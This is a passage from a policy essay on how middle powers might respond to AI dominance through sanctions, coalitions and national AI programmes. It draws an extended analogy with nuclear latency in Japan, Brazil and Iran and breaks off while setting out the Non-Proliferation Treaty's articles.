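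*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether sanctions would change the leader's mind. It models two superpowers that can race to superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, both states race if they are nearly level and fear the rival's victory more than the catastrophe. A mutual pause becomes more stable as the catastrophe looks worse or the winner's advantage gets smaller.

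The model leaves out third countries, but a simpler calculation shows how they might matter. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a pause 0 and a catastrophe −C. A state that was certain to win but faced a 15% chance of catastrophe would race if 0.85 − 0.15C were above zero, that is, if it considered a catastrophe less than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory was good. If sanctions halved the value of winning, that limit would fall to about 2.8, and a moderately worried leader might pause.

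The sanctions would have to hurt before the race ended, because nobody could enforce them against a winner with a decisive advantage. The Conjecture researchers admit that a superpower close to superintelligence might tolerate even total isolation for a while. MIRI, a California research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, avoids this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by having the United States and China lead the coalition. Weak states would then not have to coerce strong ones, but they would have to wait for both superpowers to agree.

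A treaty of this kind is also hard to combine with a joint frontier model. A coalition spending $500 billion to catch up could hardly demand that everyone else stop, unless it intended to give up its own project in exchange.

### Soft balancing and coalition diplomacy

Most of what governments have done is milder. In 2005 the political scientist Robert Pape, writing about resistance to the United States over Iraq, called this kind of response soft balancing. States use diplomacy, international institutions, economic policy and refusals to cooperate to delay a stronger state or make its plans harder to carry out, without confronting it militarily. In 2003 Turkey refused to let American ground troops invade Iraq from its territory, and France and Germany opposed the war at the United Nations, but the invasion went ahead. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth objected that calling this balancing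 exaggerated what was mostly ordinary disagreement. The same objection applies to much of AI diplomacy.

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together. "Countries that only negotiate bilaterally with hegemons negotiate from weakness," he said (The Express Tribune, *Canada's Carney urges middle powers to act boldly as global order fractures*, 2026). He said Canada was cooperating on AI with other democracies to avoid being forced to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the biggest cloud companies (Asian Century Institute, 2026).

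The coalition has since become more concrete. On 30 October 2026, Canada and the European Union (2026) issued a joint statement launching an "Alliance for the Future", a political declaration that promises closer work on supply chains and economic security. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Canada also announced it would join Europe's supercomputer programme. This is a real step towards sharing compute, although public supercomputers built for researchers provide far less of it than 3 million of Nvidia's best chips would.

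Britain's Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would seek it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's aims: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. No other government has to do anything yet. The £500 million of new money mentioned alongside it is for testing AI and strengthening defences in Britain.

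The United States and China both belong to the G20, which normally works by consensus. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) says Britain needs the support of both. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and arguments inside the British government. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued in North Carolina in September, is a very different kind of text, about productivity and growth.

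If the Manchester Compact needs the leading state's approval, it can restrain that state only as much as the state accepts. Such a compact could still be valuable for safety, but it is weak balancing. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the international deal will come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain is postponing a measure it could take without any other country's consent.

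### Why states often fail to balance

Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) explains why states may decline to balance even when they see the danger. In Powell's model, one state attacks another, and a third can help the victim, help the attacker or wait. Joining a side makes that side more likely to win, but it uses up resources, and the winners then divide the gains according to their strength. Powell found no general tendency to balance. The third state often did better by waiting or joining the attacker.

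Suppose the leader has a strength of 50, its target 30 and the third state 20, and that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength.

- If the third state balances, it has a 50% chance of receiving two-fifths of everything, which is worth 20%.
- If it joins the leader, it has a 70% chance of receiving two-sevenths, which is also worth 20%.
- If it waits, it later faces a victor that has absorbed the loser, with a strength of 80 against its own 20. It can again expect 20%.

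The choices are worth the same, except that waiting saves the cost of the fight.

Balancing works better when allies achieve more together than separately. If cooperation made the two weaker states 20% stronger, balancing would be worth about 21.8% to the third state, which would gain as long as it lost less than 1.8 points in the fight. Building a frontier model jointly offers this kind of benefit, because half a model is of little use. But the benefit shrinks as the leader gets stronger. With strengths of 90, 6 and 4, the same 20% bonus would be worth only 0.7 points.

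Free riding also makes a coalition harder to form. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued that large members of an alliance such as NATO tend to bear more than their share of the cost, because the small ones enjoy the protection anyway. Canada produces about 9% of the output of a coalition with the EU and Australia, so its share of a $500 billion project would be $45 billion. Suppose success were worth $1 trillion to the whole coalition and Canada received 9% of that, $90 billion, whether it paid or not. Canada would do better to stay out unless its absence cut the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

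A joint model can reduce this problem, because its owners can refuse access to countries that did not pay. Members of a treaty against superintelligence cannot exclude other countries in this way, because preventing a catastrophe would protect everyone.

Leicht thinks the joint project could deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch if things went well. Before the launch, someone would have to persuade voters and finance ministers, who want evidence before they spend that much. The clearest evidence of AI dominance would be a lead that no coalition could reverse, and a leader that kept its best models secret might not reveal even that in time. Moving early is also risky, because Washington could break up a new coalition most easily while it was weak.

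The June order, which lasted less than three weeks, was the clearest warning so far. Fortune (2026) still judged on 2 July that the damage was permanent, because customers now knew they might need fall-back options. But a government can arrange a fall-back by itself, with far fewer resources than a coalition would require.

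## The case for hedging with national AI programmes

A national fall-back can consist of data centres, people who know how to train and adapt models, and contracts with several suppliers. It would not stop another state from dominating AI, but hedgers want it because nobody can say how AI will develop or how the leading state will treat its customers, and a country that has relied on one supplier for years cannot replace it in a week.

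### Why keep alternatives open

Many leaders of frontier labs expect models to keep improving predictably as labs add data and computing power, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical, and Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress.

American conduct in 2026 was no easier to predict. Anthropic announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get access to Mythos, then its most advanced model. Washington issued the June order less than two weeks later. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, then lifted both restrictions. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* also cites an executive order that gives the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their release.

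Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is risky because national capacity takes years to build. The EU's first large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories, should open around mid-2028. Japan's Noetra project plans its first general model for about fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model for about 2030. A government that began only after losing access to foreign AI would go without for most of the time it took to build its own. One benefit of starting early is latency, the means to quickly build a capability it does not yet have.

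### The Carnegie matrix

The value of a fall-back depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives. This produces four scenarios, each with its own best strategy.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. More compute brings dramatic gains, and the leading labs learn to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access to its best systems. A middle power's best chance may be to control something in the AI supply chain that the United States needs.

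The other three worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage, and their names suggest how the remaining combinations would go. If the premium is large but progress is slow, the leader can still ration its best models. Other governments should negotiate for a place in the top tier, and they have time to build something themselves. If progress is fast and the premium small, powerful AI is cheap everywhere, and countries suffer if their companies and public services change too slowly. If progress is slow and the premium small, cheap models are good enough, and whoever uses them best has the advantage.

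On this reading, a national frontier model is most useful in only one of the four worlds, where progress is slow and the premium is large. If progress were fast and the premium large, the model would soon be out of date, and if the premium were small, a free model would do nearly as well. Engineers, data centres and experience of running AI are useful in all four worlds, which favours spending on this general capacity over a single flagship model.

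Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend finding a chokepoint, which they think would help in almost every future, especially the dangerous ones. They also advise governments to gather information and preserve their options, but not to wait for total clarity before acting. Taiwan would be worse off now if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But few countries can expect to build a chip industry like Taiwan's, and the Netherlands has found its chokepoint hard to use against Washington.

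The matrix has no axis for the leader's conduct and treats restrictions mainly as a result of fast progress and a large premium. But when the June order came, open models were only months behind, on Späth's figures. A government could correctly predict how the technology would develop and still lose access because of a domestic dispute in Washington.

### Four pathways

What a country chooses to build also depends on its existing strengths. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four pathways.

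| Pathway | What the government does | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Makes the country indispensable in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | It must guess which part will matter |
| Align | Commits to American or Chinese technology in return for access | United Arab Emirates | The patron's priorities may change |
| Share | Pools money, compute and rules with other countries | European Union | Members must trust one another and keep to what they agree |
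| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers with some domestic capacity | Japan, Singapore | It is expensive to manage and may make every supplier suspicious |

A country that specialises can also lose its speciality. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Many people in Britain saw the deal then as a compliment to the country's AI industry, but Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss and wants governments to have the power to block such sales.

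Hedging here refers only to how a state buys technology, a narrower meaning than in Kuik's work, so Japan can hedge while remaining a close American ally. Chatham House advises hedgers to build real independence only in defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive government services. Elsewhere, it advises them to accept dependence but make it easier to switch suppliers, by requiring different suppliers' systems to work together and by negotiating with replacements before they need them.

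Brookings reaches a similar conclusion, which it calls "modular sovereignty". It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea keep alternatives at the layers of AI where losing access would do the most damage. It suggests focusing on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and telecommunications, where buyers care which country's law governs the supplier and may refuse a cheaper Chinese product on security grounds. Competing on price would fail, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Where an American or Chinese open-weight model can be adapted cheaply and safely, Brookings recommends using it.

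Even this limited effort would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Brookings proposes to fill part of the gap with government purchasing. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works each year. Committing 1% of that to suppliers in the coalition would bring them €20 billion a year, twice the total public funding offered for the gigafactories. But a hospital that has to buy a European system may pay more for it or get a worse one, and international procurement rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers.

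### What four programmes are buying

| Programme | Public money | Compute | Model results | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, frontier project | 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors planned | An earlier project's Motif 3 ranked 10th worldwide in August 2026 | American processors |
| Japan, Noetra | – | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors planned | First model due around fiscal 2028 | American processors and cloud services |
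| Canada, Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2 billion over five years, announced in 2024 | Public supercomputers and subsidised access for companies | None of its own; the Canadian company Cohere is below the frontier | American processors and cloud services |
| EU, gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | Up to seven sites, the first around mid-2028 | None of its own; the French company Mistral is at or just below the frontier | American processors and cloud services |

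South Korea is spending the most relative to its GDP. It plans to spend 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) on AI, chips and data centres in 2027, in addition to the 4.7 trillion won for a frontier model (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). The frontier model funding alone is a little under 0.2% of GDP, while Canada's programme costs about 0.01% of GDP a year. The EU's €10 billion is about 0.05% of one year's GDP, but will be spent over several years.

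The Korean government will invest its 4.7 trillion won in the frontier project as equity, so that the public shares in any returns, and companies must match the investment. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), 3.9 trillion won is for processors and the rest is for training data. The processor budget comes to about $290,000 per processor, roughly three times the cost per chip installed in a data centre in Leicht's estimate for a joint model, so it probably covers more than the chips. South Korea plans to buy 0.3% of the number of processors that joint project would need, and Noetra about 0.9%.

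Korean developers have built strong models with few processors. In the earlier national competition, the government supplied only about 768 Nvidia B200 processors in the first half of 2026, yet all four remaining teams produced models that the research group Epoch AI lists as notable. One of these, Motif 3, was the best from any country outside the United States and China, but the judges then eliminated it. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that they gave more weight to practical use than to benchmark scores. One surviving team, led by Upstage, is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, which could eventually reduce the need for Nvidia processors.

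Japan has a second route in the start-up Sakana AI, which used to combine and adapt foreign models and is now training its own. It plans to install the model on customers' computers so that manufacturers don't have to send their data outside the company. In Europe, *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (김, 2026), a comparison of national strategies, reports that Mistral and ASML agreed in December 2026 to work together on securing compute. Mistral still relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

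A data centre on national soil doesn't end this dependence if an American company runs it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US companies to hand over data they store abroad. A Canadian government paper warned in November 2025 that such demands threaten Canada's control of its own data.

### What the insurance is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a national AI programme costs 0.2% of GDP a year and that the risk of losing access to foreign AI is 5% a year. The programme breaks even if it avoids a loss of 4% of GDP (0.2 ÷ 0.05) if access is cut off. At a 1% risk it would have to avoid a loss of 20%, and at a 10% risk only 2%. Over ten years, a 5% yearly risk adds up to a 40% chance of at least one cut-off.

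A national programme's value depends on how much of the loss it avoids. If the national system can replace only half of what the foreign one did, the cut-off has to cost 8% of GDP to justify the programme.

The length of a cut-off matters even more. To lose 4% of a year's GDP in a three-week cut-off like June's, a country would have to lose almost 70% of its output during those weeks, far more than a cut-off could plausibly cause at today's level of AI use. A year-long cut-off would have to reduce output by only 4%, which is conceivable for an economy that depended heavily on AI. The case for insurance therefore depends on long cut-offs and much heavier use of AI than today.

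A cheaper policy might also provide most of the protection. Suppose a government could store open-weight models and keep spare processors for 0.05% of GDP a year, and thereby avoid a loss of 3% of GDP. A full programme at 0.2% would cost 0.15 points more. At the same 5% risk, it would have to avoid a further 3% loss, or 6% in all, to justify the extra spending. Many national programmes that look worthwhile compared with having no fall-back would not meet that threshold.

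National AI programmes have some benefits even if a country is never cut off from foreign AI. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Singapore's SEA-LION serve languages that foreign developers may neglect, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that more and more countries want control over how AI is built and used within their borders. If ordinary use of the Korean or Japanese models recovered half the cost, the break-even loss in the first example would fall to 2% of GDP. A credible alternative might also get a country better prices from American suppliers, as it does for any large customer.

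### Prestige or protection?

Critics object that these programmes bring national prestige but leave countries dependent on the dominant state. South Korea's first project aimed for about 95% of the performance of leading models, a target that became much harder to reach when Mythos arrived. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob expects companies and public bodies to choose a frontier model over the national one if they can get it. A fall-back model that nobody uses is likely to deteriorate, because its developers get neither revenue nor feedback. Every programme in the table also still needs processors that Washington can refuse to license.

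The critics are right that self-sufficiency is out of reach. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) calls it an illusion and argues that pursuing it can backfire. But Liu's example is Japan's 2019 restriction on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own. The example seems to better support having some domestic capacity before a supplier turns hostile.

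National programmes also slow the harm a country would suffer if a foreign supplier cut it off. A company can suspend access to its model almost at once, but a chip embargo would work as slowly against a middle power as against the leader. If the processors a country already owns cannot be shut off remotely, the damage would build up over years as they wore out or became outdated. The government could use that time to negotiate or find another supplier.

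Hedgers respond to the complaint about quality by arguing that a second-best model may be enough for essential services. This is convincing where the task has a fixed standard. If last year's model can schedule hospital appointments or process tax returns properly, it can still do so after a better one appears. The argument is much weaker where the user faces competitors or adversaries. A bank defending itself with an older model may be helpless against criminals using a newer one, and an exporter may lose customers to rivals with better AI. Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, cited cybersecurity as one reason for adding a frontier project to the existing one.

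Leicht, in *import imperatives*, thinks a responsible middle power should keep its access to the very best AI because there is a decent chance that some important uses will need it. This is a reason not to replace American models, but countries that hedge can keep buying them. But the economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, warns that building European industry around American frontier labs would let those labs capture still more of it.

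How far a second-best model falls short varies by task. Britain is paying the company Doubleword to compare open-weight and closed models for public work on performance, cost, speed and energy use, and to make models cheaper to run on national computers. Switching an actual service to the fall-back model for a week would be a more demanding test. If staff could not do their jobs, the government would find out while it could still turn the foreign model back on.

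## What nuclear threshold states show about hedging

More than thirty countries have at some point held the nuclear equivalent of such a fall-back, the ability to make the material for a bomb. Most of them never built one. Japan has been in this position for decades with few political consequences. Iran came much closer to a bomb and was attacked for it twice in nine months. A government that wants AI capacity in reserve would prefer Japan's outcome, so it needs to know why the two countries were treated differently.

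### From uranium to a bomb

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who has compiled much of the data on nuclear threshold states, divides bomb-making into three steps in *Influence Without Arms* (2024). A state has to obtain fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), turn it into a weapon, and fit the weapon to a missile or other delivery system. Obtaining the material is by far the hardest step, so Fuhrmann counts a state as having nuclear latency once it can enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium, even if it has no weapon design.

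A country that enriches uranium for ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment a bomb requires. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 3–5%, and weapons usually more than 90%, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. If none of those seven are lost, a plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4%, another 163 to reach 60%, and only four more to reach 90%.

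Breakout time is how long a state would need to get from a decision to a bomb. Published estimates often cover only the time to produce material for one weapon, not the additional time to build a usable one. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimated that Iran would need about five and a half months to produce this material from natural uranium, but only one and a half from uranium enriched to just under 5%.

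### Civil programmes and deliberate hedging

A state can acquire the means to build a bomb without wanting one. Carlson (2022) points out that building an enrichment or reprocessing plant does not by itself show an intention to arm. There are good commercial reasons to have one. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering their own plants in case supplies fail.

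The standard definition of nuclear hedging, given by Ariel Levite in 2002, is a deliberate strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, a realistic option to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly with domestic technology. Vipin Narang later distinguished three kinds of hedger. Technical hedgers develop the technology and leave open whether they will build weapons. Insurance hedgers would build them if something specific went wrong, such as an ally withdrawing its protection. Hard hedgers prepare much of a weapons programme, but their leaders hold back from finishing it. Narang classes Japan as an insurance hedger. Most national AI programmes look more like technical hedging, since no government has announced what would make it try to build frontier AI.

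### Japan, Brazil and Iran

Japan has large enrichment and reprocessing facilities. At the end of 2023 it declared about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts eight kilograms as enough for one bomb. Japanese officials have sometimes used this potential in bargaining. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) describes how Tokyo threatened during the Cold War to keep its civil programme unrestricted, partly to get Washington to return Okinawa. The United States did so in 1972, though it had other reasons, including Okinawans' opposition to American rule. Decades later Joe Biden, then vice president, warned China's leader that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if Beijing did not help restrain North Korea.

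Japan's nuclear latency has cost it mainly money. Construction of its Rokkasho reprocessing plant began in 1993, and the owner has postponed completion more than twenty times. Japan also has American protection, so it is hard to tell how much latency adds to its safety.

Brazil's armed forces ran a secret enrichment programme from the late 1970s. In a 1978 document quoted by Fuhrmann, Brazil's National Security Council claimed that nuclear latency increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. But Brazil won no concession comparable to the return of Okinawa to Japan. A US law of 1978 cut off nuclear exports to countries that refused inspection of all their nuclear sites, which disrupted fuel supplies for Brazil's first power reactor. In 1991 Brazil and its rival Argentina agreed to inspect each other's facilities, and Brazil later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It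 kept its enrichment technology, which now supplies part of its reactor fuel. Brazil's main gain was being able to reassure Argentina without giving up the technology.

Iran went much further. Before June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. CFR's *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* reports that Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium had grown by about half in three months. According to *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), by the Polish institute PISM, US intelligence nevertheless thought that Iran had not resumed work on a weapon and was relying on its threshold status to deter Israel and the United States.

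On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The strikes seriously damaged the three main sites, and Israel killed an estimated 14 nuclear scientists. President Trump said Iran's capabilities were "totally obliterated". The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could rebuild them in three or four months, while the CIA expected a first warhead to take at least 12 to 24 months.

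The UN reimposed sanctions that September. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and Washington would waive sanctions without ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Fighting escalated again in July, and Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) describes the talks as stalled by late August. On 9 September the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, though Murphy expects Russia and China to prevent any concrete action (*IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran still refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad. In November the IAEA did not know the exact location of an underground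 enrichment site at Isfahan, or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

Iran's latency gained it relief from many sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement, in return for limits on enrichment, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Latency did not deter the United States and Israel from attacking, although former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani had predicted in 2005 that attacking an Iran that had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle would be "foolhardy". Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reports that officials and experts think the strikes slowed the programme significantly without eliminating it.

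### What the statistics show

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted 31 countries that gained the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, ten of which built them. They found preliminary evidence that other states were less likely to target latent states in militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), concluded instead that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They used a different research design, counted only violent disputes, and found no significant link between latency and being the target of one. Latent states were more likely to face US sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

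Fuhrmann's 2024 book offers a way to reconcile these results by separating states that were racing for a bomb from those that were not. It covers 33 countries and about 250 enrichment and reprocessing plants. One test took pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010 and estimated how the similarity of their foreign policies, measured by their UN votes, changed after one of them gained latency. The rivals' positions became 8–12% more alike for at least six years if that state's programme was restrained, but 10–32% less alike if it was racing for a bomb. Restrained programmes were also associated with fewer international crises and, for US allies, eventually with more American troops on their soil. States racing for a bomb faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

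These opposite effects could cancel out in a study that pools all latent states. At the midpoints of Fuhrmann's ranges, restrained states gain 10% and the others lose 21%, so the average effect would be close to zero if two-thirds of latent states were restrained. Mehta and Whitlark studied different outcomes, so this calculation shows only that some states could benefit even if latent states do not benefit on average.

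One weakness of Fuhrmann's finding is that it rests on data about what states were doing, while other governments respond to what they think a state is doing. Fuhrmann acknowledges that officials within one country can read the same programme differently, and treats the statistics as secondary to the case studies. To avoid attack, a hedger has to convince the most suspicious government that is able to strike it. Even if US intelligence was right that Iran had held back, Israel still saw a growing existential threat.

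### How close is close enough?

A state can influence others without building a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, describes states that threaten to build a bomb if provoked, threaten to retaliate with one later, or leave rivals unsure whether they already have one. In 1977, for example, a Yugoslav general warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if attacked.

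Volpe studied South Korea, Japan and North Korea, and argues that bargaining works best at a middle level of nuclear latency, around the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material. A state with little technology can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, while one that is close to having a bomb can't credibly promise to stop.

Suppose Washington thinks a state will build a bomb with probability *t* if refused a concession, and will keep its promise not to build one with probability *a* if the concession is granted. The concession prevents a bomb only if the state would otherwise have built one and keeps its promise, so the concession's value to Washington is roughly *t* × *a*. If every step towards a bomb makes the promise less believable, so that *a* = 1 − *t*, the value is 0.16 when *t* is 0.2, peaks at 0.25 when *t* is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when *t* is 0.9.

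Fuhrmann thinks being closer to a bomb is better, provided the state can reassure others in some other way. If inspections kept *a* at 0.8 however close the state came, the value would rise to 0.72 when *t* was 0.9. Japan fits this version, while Iran fits Volpe's. Volpe studies how states extract concessions, whereas Fuhrmann mostly studies how they deter attacks. Both think a state far from producing fissile material has little to bargain with, which is why Fuhrmann calls Poland's prospects "bleak". In August 2026, after both attacks on Iran, Fuhrmann's *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* still named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as well placed to succeed.

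### What AI latency would consist of

A state would have AI latency if it had not yet built a near-frontier model but could build one within a known time of deciding to. The components of this ability roughly correspond to those of nuclear latency.

| Part | Nuclear counterpart | What a hedger could hold | How it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Centrifuges | Processors in domestic data centres | Better chips overtake them within a few years |
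| Power | Power for the enrichment plant | Spare generation and grid connections | Slowly, unless other users take it |
| Trained staff | Nuclear scientists and engineers | People who have trained a large model | They emigrate or fall out of practice |
| Data | Uranium ore | Industrial and public records, text in national languages | Slowly, though some needs updating |
| A model a few months behind | Low-enriched uranium | A domestic or open-weight model to build on | Within months, if the frontier moves quickly |

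Breakout time also has a counterpart in AI. Suppose training a frontier model takes 100,000 processors three months. The 27,500 processors that Japan's Noetra project plans to use would need about 11 months, if the staff, data and software were ready and the chips did nothing else. Starting from an open-weight model could save much of that time, just as starting from reactor fuel shortens the time needed to build a bomb. But unlike a state with stored uranium, a country that relies on open models needs foreign developers to keep publishing them.

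Today's AI programmes are small, measured by chips. South Korea's frontier AI project has about 0.3% of the chips in Leicht's plan for a joint model. It resembles the country's laboratory-scale nuclear work, which Fuhrmann considers far less useful for deterrence than Japan's large plants.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Nuclear latency lasts longer than AI latency. Plutonium keeps for decades, and a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city. AI latency has to be renewed every few years, because a model that was at the frontier when a government decided to match it may be ordinary by the time the government succeeds. Suppose the computation needed to train a frontier model quadruples every year. A data centre that could train one in three months today would need a year to train next year's model and four years to train the one after that. Without constant new investment,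 the hedger would never catch up.

Reaching the AI frontier would also change a country's position less than acquiring nuclear weapons does. A few nuclear weapons can deter a state that has thousands, because each can do unbearable damage. A country that matched the leader's best model but had one-hundredth of the leader's chips could run far fewer copies, so it would still do much less research, cyber defence or military planning.

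Unlike stored uranium, a reserve of chips and models has everyday uses long before any breakout, so a government can justify having one without a crisis. But this also means that no clear line separates having AI from having a dangerous amount of it, which makes it hard for a state to bargain over where that line is.

Inspection would also be harder. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. A data centre is visible from outside, but the same chips can serve a tax office or train a cyber weapon. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so entangled that checking them would expose a state's military and economic secrets. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that fear of a rival's breakthrough could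 prompt a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were impossible. Japan and Brazil depended on inspectors to demonstrate their restraint, but a state hedging with AI has no comparable way to do so yet.

### Leverage, pressure and attack

The most dependable kind of AI latency is a fallback that can keep essential services running for a year or more, which makes a threat to cut off access less frightening. A government with this fallback doesn't have to convince anyone that it could reach the frontier. It also has little need to reassure other countries, because old models running hospitals and tax offices don't threaten them.

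Using AI latency to win concessions is much harder. The country, or more likely a coalition, would need enough chips and experienced staff to get within perhaps a year of the frontier. The leader would also have to dislike the prospect of their catching up. Fuhrmann notes that Japan's nuclear leverage over Washington would disappear if the United States welcomed a Japanese bomb, as Trump has sometimes seemed to. Washington might hardly care about a slightly weaker Japanese or European model sold in its home market. It would care more if the model's owners might publish its parameters or share them with China, but that threat would also make the owners look less trustworthy. A coalition could reduce this distrust by letting outsiders verify what its largest data centres were training, in exchange for guaranteed access to American models.

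Pressure is likely to come early, before the hedging state has anything to bargain with. In the early 1970s South Korea tried to acquire plutonium technology to stop the United States from withdrawing troops. Washington threatened the wider relationship, and in 1976 Seoul cancelled its planned purchase of a French reprocessing plant. A state hedging against AI dominance is vulnerable to similar pressure while it waits for the processors it has ordered. Buying chips gradually for plainly civilian uses would attract less attention than announcing a rapid push to build frontier AI.

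A military attack is much less likely against an ally. Iran was a longstanding enemy of both countries that bombed it, and it had a growing uranium stockpile that inspectors could not fully account for. An AI programme would be in most danger if the leading state thought it was secret, military, close to a decisive capability and linked to a rival. Data centres are easier to find than canisters of uranium, so a hedger would struggle to protect its computing capacity the way Iran has protected some of its nuclear capacity.

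Latency is least useful against an opponent that can win quickly. Fuhrmann thinks a state facing a rapid invasion would have to be within days of a bomb for its latency to help, because otherwise the invader could overthrow its government first. A country months behind the AI frontier would have the same problem if AI gave the leading state a decisive military advantage. It would have to use its leverage earlier, while the leading state still had a rival.

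## The case for accepting restraint in return for shared benefits

Most countries lacked the enrichment plants that gave Japan bargaining power, but they still renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for limits on their neighbours, help with civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Several researchers have proposed a similar exchange for AI, which may be the best option available to a government that cannot afford a national AI programme or a share in a joint one.

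### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

Nuclear control began with an offer of shared benefits. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency to distribute for medicine, farming and electricity. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) traces the later laws and institutions of nuclear control back to this speech. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the United States supplied research reactors to dozens of countries in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use. Some of this help ended up in weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor, using American heavy water.

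The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Five of its eleven articles make up the bargain (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

| Article | Who is bound | Duty or right |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others make them |
| II | All other members | Not to receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
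| III | All other members, and exporters | To accept IAEA inspection, and to export nuclear material only under inspection |
| IV | Everyone | A right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty on those able to help others develop it |
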